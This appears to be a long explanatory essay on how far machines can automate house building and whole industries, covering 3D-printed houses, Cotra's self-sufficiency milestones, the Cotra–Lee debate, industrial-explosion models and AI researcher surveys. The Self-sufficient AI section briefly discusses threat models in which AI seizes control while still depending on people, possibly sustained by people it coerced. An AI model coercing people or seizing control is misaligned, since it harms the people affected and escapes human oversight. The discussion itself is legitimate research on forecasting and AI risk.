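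Digging also takes little labour, about 21 hours per house for excavation contractors in 1969. Construction firms have used excavators with nobody in the cab on large open sites such as solar farms, where the machine can follow a digital plan for long stretches. A house plot is smaller, may have old pipes under it, and usually has people walking around. Some builders make foundations with the same concrete printers they use for walls. Fabbaloo's *COBOD Reveals Real-World Cost and Time Savings From 3DCP Project* reports the printer maker's claim that a Colorado company printed the foundation of a 140-square-metre house in two working days.

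Machines have taken over more of the work on walls than on any other part of the house, and they do it in three ways. Bricklaying machines are the most direct substitute for a person. AI Home Building, an unsigned website and so a weak source, says that the SAM100 lays 800 to 1,200 bricks a day, while a mason lays 300 to 500. The machine works best on long, plain walls, such as those of a warehouse. A house has more corners and windows, and the site estimates that a machine there might reduce the bricklaying crew by 30 to 50 percent, since people still have to operate it and bring it materials.

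Concrete printers pump a special mix through a moving nozzle and build walls in layers, leaving openings for windows and doors. All3DP's *Are 3D Printed Houses Cheaper?* reports that printers from SQ4D and ICON each need three workers on site to watch them.

Most American houses have wooden frames, which robots can build in a factory. Fortune (2024) reports one company's claim that its robots make a house frame in two to five hours, instead of the usual four to five weeks. The hours are the robots' running time, while the weeks include nights, weekends and waits for deliveries. A truck still has to bring the frame to the site, and a crew has to put it up. Green Builder Media's *Tech Brings Us Closer to Lower Cost, Higher Performance Homes* describes a factory where two robots can frame walls around windows and doors if trained to do so. Because wood varies, they also have to learn to detect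 whether a nail has gone in properly.

Even if robots eliminated all the work that carpentry contractors did in 1969, 83 percent of the on-site hours would remain, which limits the speed-up to 1.2 times.

### From the roof to the finished rooms

Roofing accounts for 3.9 percent of the cost. Factories already make many roof trusses, but someone has to lift them into place and then cover them, sometimes in wind and rain. Nailing shingles to an open slope is repetitive enough for a specialised machine. Chimneys and edges are harder because the roofer has to cut and fold the material to fit. A humanoid robot would also have to keep its balance on the slope, because it could kill someone below if it fell.

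Wiring, plumbing, heating and air conditioning together cost more than the frame. An electrician in a new house drills through the studs, pulls the cables, connects the boxes and tests the circuits. She does most of this before the drywall goes up, so she can see the whole route and has drawings to follow. Wiring a new house should therefore be easier for a robot than repairing an old one. But the robot would still have to handle long, flexible cables, and the best evidence so far comes from connectors that a robot can easily see and reach.

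These systems seem to account for a growing share of costs. In NAHB's surveys, their share rose from 13.4 percent in 2013 to 19.2 percent in 2024, while framing's fell from 19.1 to 16.6 percent. Different builders answered each time, and Lynch warns against firm comparisons between years. If the trend is real, robots have made the most progress on framing, which is a shrinking share of costs.

Installing drywall mainly involves hanging the boards and finishing the seams. Finishing suits machines better because it means covering large flat areas evenly, and a machine from the company Canvas can spray on the compound and sand it smooth. People still hang the boards, set up the machine and finish the places it can't reach. With insulation, too, filling an open wall is much easier for a machine than fitting material tightly around pipes.

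The remaining interior work includes cabinets, trim, floors, tiles, lights and taps. It is the most expensive stage in the table and involves many small jobs that each need different tools and materials. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* reports that in July 2026 Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in. Hanging a cabinet door so that it closes properly is much harder.

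Inspectors check the work at several points, including before the walls are closed. Vernon expects inspectors to become a bottleneck if robots build quickly, and suggests that a small team at city hall could watch video from the robots instead. Robots could photograph every joint before covering it, which human crews rarely do. But if the builder's robots choose what to film, the inspection is less independent, so an inspector would still want to test some joints with separate instruments.

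After the family moves in, doors will stick and pipes may leak. An AI builder that can't get these problems fixed has not fully replaced a human builder.

### What "a robot built a house" usually means

Stories about houses built by robots usually cover only how the walls were built. Global Construction Review's *Ireland gets world’s first printed social houses* describes a well-documented example, a terrace of three council houses in Dundalk, Ireland. Each house has three bedrooms and about 110 square metres over two floors, according to Louth County Council's *New 3D Construction Printed Social Housing project underway in Dundalk*.

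The builder, Harcourt Technologies, used a printer from the Danish company COBOD. The printer made load-bearing cavity walls with two layers of unreinforced concrete, each 10 centimetres thick, according to Irish Construction's *First 3D Printed Social Housing Project Built to New ISO/ASTM Standard*. Printing took 12 days, and the printer was on site for 18 working days, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The table compares the project with the builder's figures for ordinary construction, assuming that the walls did not overlap with other work.

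| Part of the project | Printed | Conventional | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 18 working days | 44 | 26 |
| Everything else | 114 | 159 | 45 |
| Total | 132 | 203 | 71 |

We can't credit the printer with the whole 35 percent reduction in time. It ran on only 9 percent of the working days, and most of the time saved came from work it did not do. Perhaps the builder planned the other trades better, or some of them could start while the printer was running. The 203 days could also describe a typical project that was harder in other ways.

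These figures are in days, so the human hours can only be estimated roughly. If the machine printed for eight hours on each of the 12 days, it ran for 96 hours. Three people looking after it for 18 eight-hour days would have worked 432 hours. If an average of four people worked on the site during the other 114 days, they would have added about 3,650 hours. The total is more than 4,000 human hours, or over 40 per hour of printing. The crew sizes are guesses, but halving them still gives about 20 human hours per hour of printing.

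The printer was also slower than its maker, COBOD, advertises. COBOD says its system can print one storey of an average family house in a day, according to RICS, the British surveyors' institution. At Dundalk, three two-storey houses took 12 days, an average of two days for each of the six storeys.

The difference between printing time and building time is often even larger. A two-storey house in Perth, Australia, took 18 hours to print, but the whole project took five months because people had to add the roof, wiring, flooring and everything else, according to New Atlas. BNP Media's *3-D Printed Houses* adds that printing "days" may be spread over a longer period and that publicity often leaves out finishing time.

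Even the walls can take much longer than the printing time suggests. Diggs-McGee, Kreiger and colleagues (2021), in *Print Time vs. Elapsed Time*, describe a US Army trial that tried to print a 48-square-metre hut without stopping. They distinguish three measures:

- print time, when the nozzle is moving and releasing concrete, which came to 14 hours;
- elapsed time, which adds delays and work such as setting up and cleaning, and came to 31.2 hours;
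- construction time, from the start of the print to the end, which came to five days.

They consider it misleading to report only the first measure, although most companies and researchers do. None of the three measures counts labour, since two workers or ten could be working in any given hour.

Building a house quickly isn't good evidence of automation. Vernon describes a competition in the early 1980s in which human crews took under three hours to build an ordinary house that met the building code. Professionals had spent months planning the build, and many workers stood around waiting for their few minutes of work.

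Some printer companies claim to cut labour costs by up to 80 percent. *3D Concrete Printed Construction Systems Part 2* (2023), a report for the US housing department, finds the available data on labour and cost too incomplete to compare printing with ordinary construction. The printer maker Constructions-3D budgets $113,000 for a 104-square-metre house. Over half of that goes on roofing, carpentry, plumbing, heating, wiring, flooring, floor insulation and partition walls, so such a saving for the whole house looks unlikely.

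Printing can also create work for other trades. In the tests that HUD describes, workers had to drill through a printed wall to install a plumbing line, and water leaked in around a window and a door. Builders can solve such problems with better methods, but someone has to drill the holes and seal the gaps.

### A test for the full milestone

A claim that machines can build a house should mean more than that they once printed one's walls. The following test would be hard to pass without that ability:

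1. An independent tester chooses an ordinary plot with road access, water and electricity nearby. Nobody prepares it for the machines.
2. After the developers have finished training the system, the tester writes a client's brief for a detached house of 150 to 250 square metres. The brief includes requests that no plan in the training data satisfies. Once the frame is up, the client asks to move a door.
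3. The house goes through the same permits and inspections as any other and meets the local building code.
4. Between the brief and the handover, no person works on the site, steers or advises a machine from elsewhere, or repairs a machine. The client may make choices, suppliers may deliver ordinary building products to the roadside, and public inspectors may do their usual work.
5. The job takes no more than a year and costs no more than the lowest of three local builders' bids. The cost includes the machines and the computing.
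6. An inspector whom the developer neither chooses nor pays opens ten hidden places at random, tests the wiring and plumbing, and sprays the windows and doors with water. The inspector returns after two years, and the machines have to repair any defects by themselves.
7. The system completes ten houses on different plots, and at least nine pass.

The rule about labour is the easiest to evade. A company could truthfully say that nobody touched a tool even if remote operators took control whenever the robots had difficulty. The tester should therefore record all communication with the machines and count anyone ready to take over as a worker. A safety guard who keeps visitors away counts as a worker only if the guard also helps the robots, for example by freeing one that is stuck.

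The test includes a request to move a door because real clients change their minds. Moving the door may require a new support over the opening, a new route for a cable and a corrected drawing for the inspector. A system that can only follow a plan made in advance would probably fail this part of the test.

A year is generous, since the average house in the 1969 survey took about 21 weeks. Vernon imagines that a hundred humanoids could build most houses in a day, but they would have to work at human speed almost without pause. Working 20 hours a day, they would finish a house that needs 2,200 hours of labor in just over three days if they were three times slower than people, and in 11 days if they were ten times slower. Neither figure includes the time concrete needs to harden.

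The cost limit matters because cheap robots may lower prices less than people expect. Vernon assumes that labour makes up half of construction costs, so an 80 percent cut in wages would make a new home about 25 percent cheaper. In the 1969 survey, wages and benefits for on-site workers were only 23 percent of construction costs. At that share, the same wage cut would make the home about 11 percent cheaper. The two shares may differ partly because of what each counts as labour, since contractors also pay office staff, whom the survey figure excludes.

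Ten houses are too few to establish high reliability. If nine of the ten passed, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 56 percent. Building hundreds of test houses would be very expensive, but repeated tests of separate trades could provide some of the missing evidence.

When a system fails the labour rule, the test should also report how many hours people worked, because a fail alone doesn't show how much labour the system saved. For example, a system would fail if people spent 22 hours on a house that normally takes 2,200, even though it removed 99 percent of the on-site labour.

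### Easier versions

Relaxing one condition at a time gives milestones that machines might reach sooner.

| Version | What the machines do | What people may do | When it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trade alone | Wire a new house from unfamiliar drawings | Every other trade | An electrical inspector finds nothing to correct |
| Shell | Build foundations, walls and roof, and fit windows and doors | Everything inside | It is structurally sound and keeps out sprayed water |
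| Factory-made house | Make the parts and assemble them on the plot | Supply raw materials and standard products | It passes the full test, with factory labour counted |
| House under AI direction | Design the house, plan the work and check it | All the physical work, with no building experience | It passes the same inspections as the full test |
| Repair in an old house | Find and fix an unknown fault | Describe the problem and open the door | The fault is gone and the wall is whole again |

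Wiring is a good choice for the single trade because surveys of AI researchers already include forecasts of when machines will be able to do it. The test should include both the rough wiring in the open frame and the more delicate work of fitting sockets and lights after the walls are finished.

The Dundalk houses would not pass as shells. The printer made the walls, but a shell also needs a roof and windows, all built without human help. Building a shell this way would still be a real advance, since many of the finished parts would have to meet precisely at their edges and stay dry.

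A house built by unskilled people under AI direction would test the AI's knowledge without robots. Suppose six adults who have never worked in construction wear cameras and follow the AI's spoken instructions. The AI would have to order materials, explain each step and notice when someone has installed a pipe at the wrong slope. A second group should get the same plans, tools and money, with books and ordinary videos instead of the AI. Without that comparison, we couldn't tell how much the AI contributed and how much the people worked out for themselves.

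The law often reserves electrical and gas work for licensed people, and mistakes can kill. Licensed tradespeople would therefore have to supervise this work, with the power to stop anything dangerous, and the tester would record each time they stepped in. If the AI passed, the main remaining obstacles to a robot crew would be the robots' bodies and the control of their movements. If it failed, giving robots better hands would not be enough to replace the human crew.

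The repair is a much smaller job than building a house, but parts of it are harder. There may be no drawings, previous owners may have changed the wiring, and the family may be living in the house during the work. The electrician in the house with the dead sockets has to decide where to open the wall before she can see the fault. Repairs and new wiring need separate tests, because a robot that wires new houses perfectly could fail at the repair, and one that can do repairs might be too slow to wire a whole house.

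### Does prefabrication count?

Full automation concerns the output, so prefabrication can count. If a factory made complete rooms and machines joined them on the plot, all without human labour, building the house would be fully automated even if no robot used a builder's tools.

Moving work into a factory can look like eliminating it. Suppose a house that took 2,200 hours to build on site now takes 500 hours on site and 1,200 in a factory. On-site labour has fallen by 77 percent, but total labour has fallen by only 23 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics saw a similar shift in the 1960s, when prefabricated parts moved jobs from construction to manufacturing. A factory-made house should pass only if the count includes everyone who works on it in the factory, on the road and at the plot.

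Factories make automation easier because the light is constant, the floor is flat and each panel arrives in a known position, much like the car frames that conventional robots weld. But they still rely on people for much of the work. Vikas Enti, who is developing robots for one such factory, told Robotics & Automation News (2026) that his company aims to automate about 60 to 80 percent of the work. For now, its robots mainly measure, cut, fasten and move the parts of wall and ceiling panels. People lead the assembly of the panels into larger modules, install the wiring, plumbing and heating, finish the rooms and do everything on site. If the target refers to hours of work, reaching it would leave people with 20 to 40 percent of those hours, which would limit the speed-up to between 2.5 and 5 times.

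Building houses in factories has also been a difficult business. Katerra raised billions of dollars to do it and went bankrupt, as Lumafield's *Why has manufacturing gotten dramatically cheaper for 200 years, and construction hasn't?* recounts. Its failure shows that a large investment is not enough, though one company's failure doesn't show that the approach can't work.

A prefabricated-house factory could avoid the test by offering only a few standard houses for flat plots. Having the tester write the brief and choose the plot is meant to prevent this. A factory that could make an unfamiliar design, deliver it to a sloping site and have machines connect it to the water supply would meet every condition, but it would show little about whether robots can work in places that weren't designed for them. That matters because most of the houses people will live in over the next few decades already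 exist, and work such as rewiring has to be done on site.

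## Industry that could run without people

The full test for building a house allows suppliers to deliver ordinary products to the roadside, so people could have made the cables, cement and robots. Ajeya Cotra uses a thought experiment to judge whether whole industries could do without people. She imagines removing everyone who works in a sector, leaving the machines to continue the work, and asks how far output would fall.

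### Taking the people out

Cotra points out in a 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that in every major sector, losing all human labor would always have cut output by 100 percent. Farmers have far better machines now than in the year 1000, but if nobody could do any farm work, the combine harvesters would sit unused and people would starve, just as they would have then.

Cotra defines three thresholds for measuring progress from there. Suppose people and machines together produce *Y*, the machines alone would produce *M*, and the people alone would produce *P*. A sector reaches

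- adequacy when *M* > 0, so machines can produce something unaided, however slowly;
- parity when *M* > *P*, so losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people;
- supremacy when *M* > *Y*, so output would rise if the people left.

Farm machines fail even the first of these. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90 percent if farmers stopped using machines, but they would fall by 100 percent without farmers. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines depend on each other. A machine can therefore contribute a great deal even if it can't do anything without people.

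AI has reached supremacy in chess, so anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers alone. A person teamed with a computer adds only cost, though the team can still draw against another computer if the person accepts every move their computer suggests.

Parity can be a lower bar than it sounds. If farmers without machines could grow 8 percent of today's harvest, machines that could grow 9 percent without people would have reached parity, though losing the farmers would still cause a famine. The bar also depends on which machines we take away from people. For AI research, Cotra removes the AIs but lets people keep their other software and computers. If people lost their computers too, they couldn't train a model, so AI research would reach parity as soon as it reached adequacy.

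### AI research and AI production

Cotra expects two sectors, AI research and AI production, to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers chips, chip factories, the companies that equip those factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. Each sector has three thresholds, which makes six milestones.

| Threshold | AI research | Cotra's guess for research | AI production |
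|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI agents alone make some progress | Within a couple of years, possibly already | Machines alone make and power some chips |
| Parity | Losing the AIs slows progress more than losing the researchers | About two years later | Losing the AIs and robots cuts output more than losing the workers |
| Supremacy | Progress speeds up if the researchers leave | Within another year | Output rises if the workers leave |

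When she wrote the post, Cotra thought that agents left to do all AI research would probably get stuck and stop making progress within weeks. She wasn't sure, because agents could already run for a long time, delegate work and leave notes for each other. Tens of thousands of them might make slow progress over the years by writing enormous amounts of terrible code. AIs could become adequate for this work without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could only just do it. A small trial, such as giving agents a fixed set of chips and a month without human help, would provide some evidence.

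She expects the later research milestones to follow quickly because, at parity, millions of AIs rather than thousands of people would in effect be doing AI research. The resulting systems would probably learn new skills, including how to run robots, mines and chip factories, from far less data than today's systems need. AI production would then mainly require enough machines for AI to control and enough places that allow it to control them.

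This step from research to production is the weakest part of the forecast. Robots still learn largely from demonstrations and practice, and faster research may not remove the need for experience. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the argument that AI must fail in real conditions to improve. If so, developers have to wait for the data and for people willing to be test subjects.

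Production supremacy would extend far beyond chips. Cotra thinks people would then be worse than useless for any goal that an outsider could check by looking at the physical result, such as mining ore, building a house or sending something into space.

### AI that could outlive people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone. AI would reach it if the AI systems and their physical infrastructure could keep making more copies of the AIs indefinitely after every human suddenly died. If people left only one sector, those in other sectors could still supply it with fuel and spare parts, but this milestone rules out such help.

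With today's kind of hardware, the AIs would have to do at least the following:

1. **Keep running.** Robots would repair and eventually replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them.
2. **Make more copies.** More efficient software could at first fit more AIs onto the same chips. After that, the AIs would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power plants.
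3. **Keep growing.** They would need new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out. They would also have to cope with their own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

The word "indefinitely" makes the definition much stricter. A data centre with a warehouse full of spare parts might run for a long time even if no machine could make another transformer.

Self-sufficient AI is a different target from full automation of human work. Machines would have to wire data centres, but not find electrical faults in occupied kitchens, look after patients or teach children. Ability alone would not make AI self-sufficient, however. Suppose AI could maintain power plants through robots, but people still did the job. If those people died, the AIs might not be able to build and deploy the robots in time.

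Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of her definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their work once they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. A delay that short is more plausible for AI companies than for mines and power grids. She responds that AI companies could take over the slower parts of the supply chain themselves.

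Cotra is interested in this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also doom themselves. But AIs might seize control while still depending on human workers, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

### How many people would AI still need?

Self-sufficiency would come late, so Cotra also suggests weaker milestones. The most useful is probably the number of people needed to sustain a given population of AIs. She guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people, and would like someone to map the supply chain and track the number over time. If it fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI might be able to sustain itself with only the people it had coerced or won over.

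Suppose 50 million people are needed today. If machines took over 95 percent of the work, 2.5 million people would still be needed, and at 99 percent, 500,000 would. Reducing the number to 5,000 would require machines to do 99.99 percent of the work. This assumes the AI population stays the same size. If it grew tenfold with the same technology, it would need about ten times as many people.

Workers directed by an AI might not need much training. In their debate, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Lee thinks a society that works this way could be technically possible at least a decade before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

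Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take to do the jobs that robots can't. Cotra imagines millions of robots and asks whether a few thousand people could be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, because those jobs are spread all over the world. If an essential mine in Chile has one job that its robots can't do, somebody has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables.

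A rough calculation supports Lee's point. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If 10,000 sites each needed one person on duty, they would employ 42,000 people, even if each person had only a few minutes of work a day. Robots that could do unfamiliar odd jobs, even slowly and clumsily, might therefore save far more hours of labour than they spent working.

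### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Lee doubts that robots of this kind will be the cheapest option. He says that for most tasks, a simpler machine bolted to the floor can already do 90 percent of the work if a person sets a box of parts beside it. He expects companies to keep combining specialised machines with people, automating 95 to 99 percent of a job and hiring someone for the rest.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks. Engineers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised programs, but coding, conversation and essay writing improved at around the same time, because developers trained language models on a very broad range of text. She thinks physical work will follow a similar pattern. The companies' own demonstrations of one-shot learning are some evidence for this, but they don't show that one robot can handle all the odd jobs at a mine.

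This stems from their disagreement about whether brains or bodies are holding robots back. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive ability within ten years, but he expects a shortage of suitable bodies. Cotra replies that if the brains were good enough for the bodies we already make, the question would be how fast factories could produce more. Lee agrees that production and cost tend to follow predictable curves once manufacturing takes off, but he doubts that anyone can predict when robots will become durable and easy to repair.

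Durability matters even more when robots have to build their own replacements. Suppose it takes *c* robot-hours to make a new robot, including the mining and the parts, and each robot lasts *T* working hours. Then a share *c*/*T* of the fleet has to work on replacing worn-out robots. If *c* is 1,000 and *T* is 10,000, that share is a tenth. If *T* is only 1,000, it is the whole fleet, which leaves no robots to maintain the data centres.

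Lee's distrust of forecasts of fast progress comes from his reporting. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he thought such robots would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but they still aren't. His experience is a useful warning that a working machine may take a long time to become widespread. However, delivering lunch has thin profit margins, and companies would have much stronger reasons to automate something as valuable as chip production.

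Another problem is that workers in chip production know many things nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists each know which settings prevent which faults on one particular machine.

Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent AIs could also rediscover much of it by experiment. The first reply is convincing for a leading chip factory, where every extra chip is valuable, but less convincing for the thousands of small suppliers behind the factory, as the interviewer, Clara Collier, points out. Cotra again relies on general-purpose robots for those suppliers.

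She forecasts that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her January 2026 post she says it might arrive within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Once someone builds a robot with all the necessary human abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million to a billion affordable ones.

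Cotra and Lee differ partly over a route that doesn't involve ordinary robots. Cotra thinks highly intelligent AIs might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently capable AI might find a way, but he thinks developing the technology could take decades. He notes that aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and has a bird's energy efficiency.

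Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would lengthen her timeline for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if machines did not take over more of the work in chip factories and power production. She also wants to see how quickly robot hands improve. Lee would shorten his timeline if humanoids became cheaper, more capable and easier to repair faster than he expects. He would count even a rapid rise in the number of mediocre humanoids as a sign that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential.

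By these standards, the news from 2026 somewhat supports Cotra's view. General AI models became much better at controlling simulated robots, and humanoid robot shipments grew several-fold in a year. But shipment figures don't show how long the robots last, and many of the robots entertain visitors instead of doing work that would otherwise need a person.

### When robots build robots

Factories can already make more machines but not more workers. If robots and AI could do all the work of production, industry could use its output to build more factories and robots, and growth would compound. Researchers call this an industrial explosion. In 2025, Davidson and Hadshar, writing for the research group Forethought, described a process that begins with AI directing human workers and moves on to robots building robots.

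AI could direct human workers until there are enough robots. In an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in October 2025, Cotra said that AIs better than any human expert at computer work would probably arrive in the early 2030s. They could use human labour to build robots for themselves, and she thought they might automate the whole chain from raw materials to chips within a year or two.

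Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models this transition in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and expects it to take longer. He assumes that AI can do the work people do at a competitive cost but that technology otherwise stays the same. Investors would then compete for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first and factories might hire more people. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, but total output would still take several years to double. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains that the delay arises because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and raw metal, for fast growth.

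Denain and Rivière's production estimates leave out robots that build robots. Such robots would speed up production only after the first few waves, when many capable robots were already at work.

Growth would become much faster once the economy had adjusted. To estimate how fast, Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The method is easiest to see in an economy with a single industry. If each dollar of yearly output uses up *a* dollars of materials, wears out *d* dollars of equipment and requires *k* dollars of equipment in place, and the industry reinvests everything left over, its growth rate is

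*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*,

and its output doubles in about 0.69/*g* years. For example, if *a* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.8, then *g* is 0.5 a year and output doubles in 1.4 years. The actual model, which *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* describes, has 398 industries plus robots and computing, and finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest. The table gives its doubling times after allowing for construction delays and poorer ores.

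| Use of output | Factories at emergency capacity | Factories running 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| All reinvested | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Some consumed by people | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Binder notes that other estimates assuming full automation, including Davidson and Hadshar's, also give doubling times of about a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows production methods to change and estimates doubling times of four to eight months.

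These estimates describe what could happen after full automation, so they are not evidence that it is near. Binder says AI is not yet close to the ability he assumes, and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He argues that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen.

### What could slow it down

The assumed robot is also much better than today's. It costs $30,000, works around the clock at human speed and replaces about four full-time workers. At a wage of $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. A robot that worked 20 hours a day would need about 21 weeks at a third of human speed and about 71 weeks at a tenth. At the slower speed, it would never pay for itself if it wore out after a year. In the model, the economy would still double in just over two years at current factory hours even if robots cost ten times as much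 and replacing labour took ten times as much computing. Lee's concern about repairs therefore mainly affects when growth could start.

Readers of Part 1 suggested that chips could be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital the economy needs, but he admitted that his broad industry categories might hide the problem. That is a serious weakness, because a sector that is small in dollars can still delay everything else if its machines take years to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

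Another reader asked who would buy the products. Factories that mostly build more factories don't need many consumers at first, but someone still has to want the growth. Binder points out that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. This leaves room for more than three doublings before consumer demand runs out, and governments might keep expanding industry beyond that because industrial capacity also provides military power.

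History also supports the sceptics, since electricity, radio and computers changed daily life without raising growth in the leading economies much above 2 percent a year. Cotra replies that growth did accelerate during the Industrial Revolution, and that none of those later inventions could replace the workers needed to make more of them. Full automation would replace those workers, so the historical pattern is better evidence against expecting full automation soon than against rapid growth once it exists.

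Machines might also be unable to do a few tasks. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one. Growth would be slower than in his model because these workers would have to retrain and many would have to move to remote mines and power lines, but it could still be very fast by today's standards. If the remaining task were essential, an economy producing 20 times as much as today's would still fail Cotra's adequacy test, because output would fall to zero if the people left.

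## Forecasts of full automation

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is 50 years away. Larger groups of experts are no closer to agreement. In the longest-running survey of AI researchers, forecasts depend more on which of two nearly equivalent questions the researchers get than on when they answer.

### Two questions, 56 years apart

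AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It asks some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others about full automation of labour (FAOL), achieved when machines can do the same for every occupation. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The forecasts therefore concern what machines could do at a competitive price, possibly long before employers use them.

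The table shows when each survey gave a 50 percent chance of reaching the two targets.

| Survey | Researchers | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the last survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. That was ten months before the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and almost two years before another completed 41 percent. The researchers might well forecast earlier dates today.

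The sample also leaves people out. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, some from people it had invited by mistake. This 10 percent response rate is low, though most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. A bigger problem may be that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws it from.

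Those researchers might give earlier dates. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed Anthropic's staff and the US public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but they also work for a company that sells it. Part of the gap could reflect a real difference between the two groups' jobs, since Anthropic's staff do much of their work at a computer.

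### Why the two dates differ so much

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. HLMI would then guarantee FAOL, and for any year *t*,

*P*(FAOL by *t*) ≥ *P*(HLMI by *t*).

The FAOL date should therefore be no later than the HLMI date, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later. Each researcher may still be consistent, because different people answered the two questions. However, two samples from the same population should not differ this much if they understood the targets in the same way.

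Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so large, but think the definitions and the way the questions are asked may contribute. Respondents in the FAOL group first consider particular occupations, such as surgeon, and think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing such a job may lead them to give a much later date than respondents who have only read the words "every task". Only the HLMI group is told to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this difference seems too small to explain a gap of decades unless respondents think a major disruption is very likely.

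Some respondents may also think a job includes more than its tasks. The electrician is responsible for her work if it overheats, and a researcher could doubt that a machine will ever take on that responsibility, even after reading the instruction to ignore human advantages. AI Impacts could test these explanations by asking the HLMI group, before they give a date, to name the last task machines will master. If their dates moved toward 2098, the order of the questions would explain much of the gap.

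Summaries of the survey add to the confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the gap as a framing effect but describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much weaker target than the survey's, which was to do every task better and more cheaply. If the survey had asked researchers about the weaker target, a later date for FAOL would make sense.

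The wording changed the forecast date about three times as much as eight years of progress did, since the HLMI date moved by 19 years between 2016 and 2024. This is a good reason not to treat either date as a measurement of how far away full automation is. The direction of change is somewhat more informative, because both dates became earlier in each of the last two surveys.

The groups also disagreed less about the near future. In 2023 the HLMI group gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and the FAOL group gave the same chance by 2037, a difference of ten years, compared with 69 years for a 50 percent chance.

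Some of the later dates depend on calculation as well as opinion. Each researcher gives three points, either the years by which the chance reaches certain levels or the chances by certain years. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then average the curves:

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*.

The 2023 figure of 2047 is the year in which this average curve reaches 50 percent, and a typical researcher may not have given that date. Suppose one researcher thinks the milestone has an even chance of happening within 10 years and another thinks it has an even chance within 100. If each thinks the yearly chance stays constant until it happens, the average curve reaches 50 percent after about 26 years, although neither researcher gave that as the point of even chances. Researchers who give chances by certain years look no more than about 50 years ahead, so for many of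 them a date such as 2116 comes from extending the curve beyond their answers.

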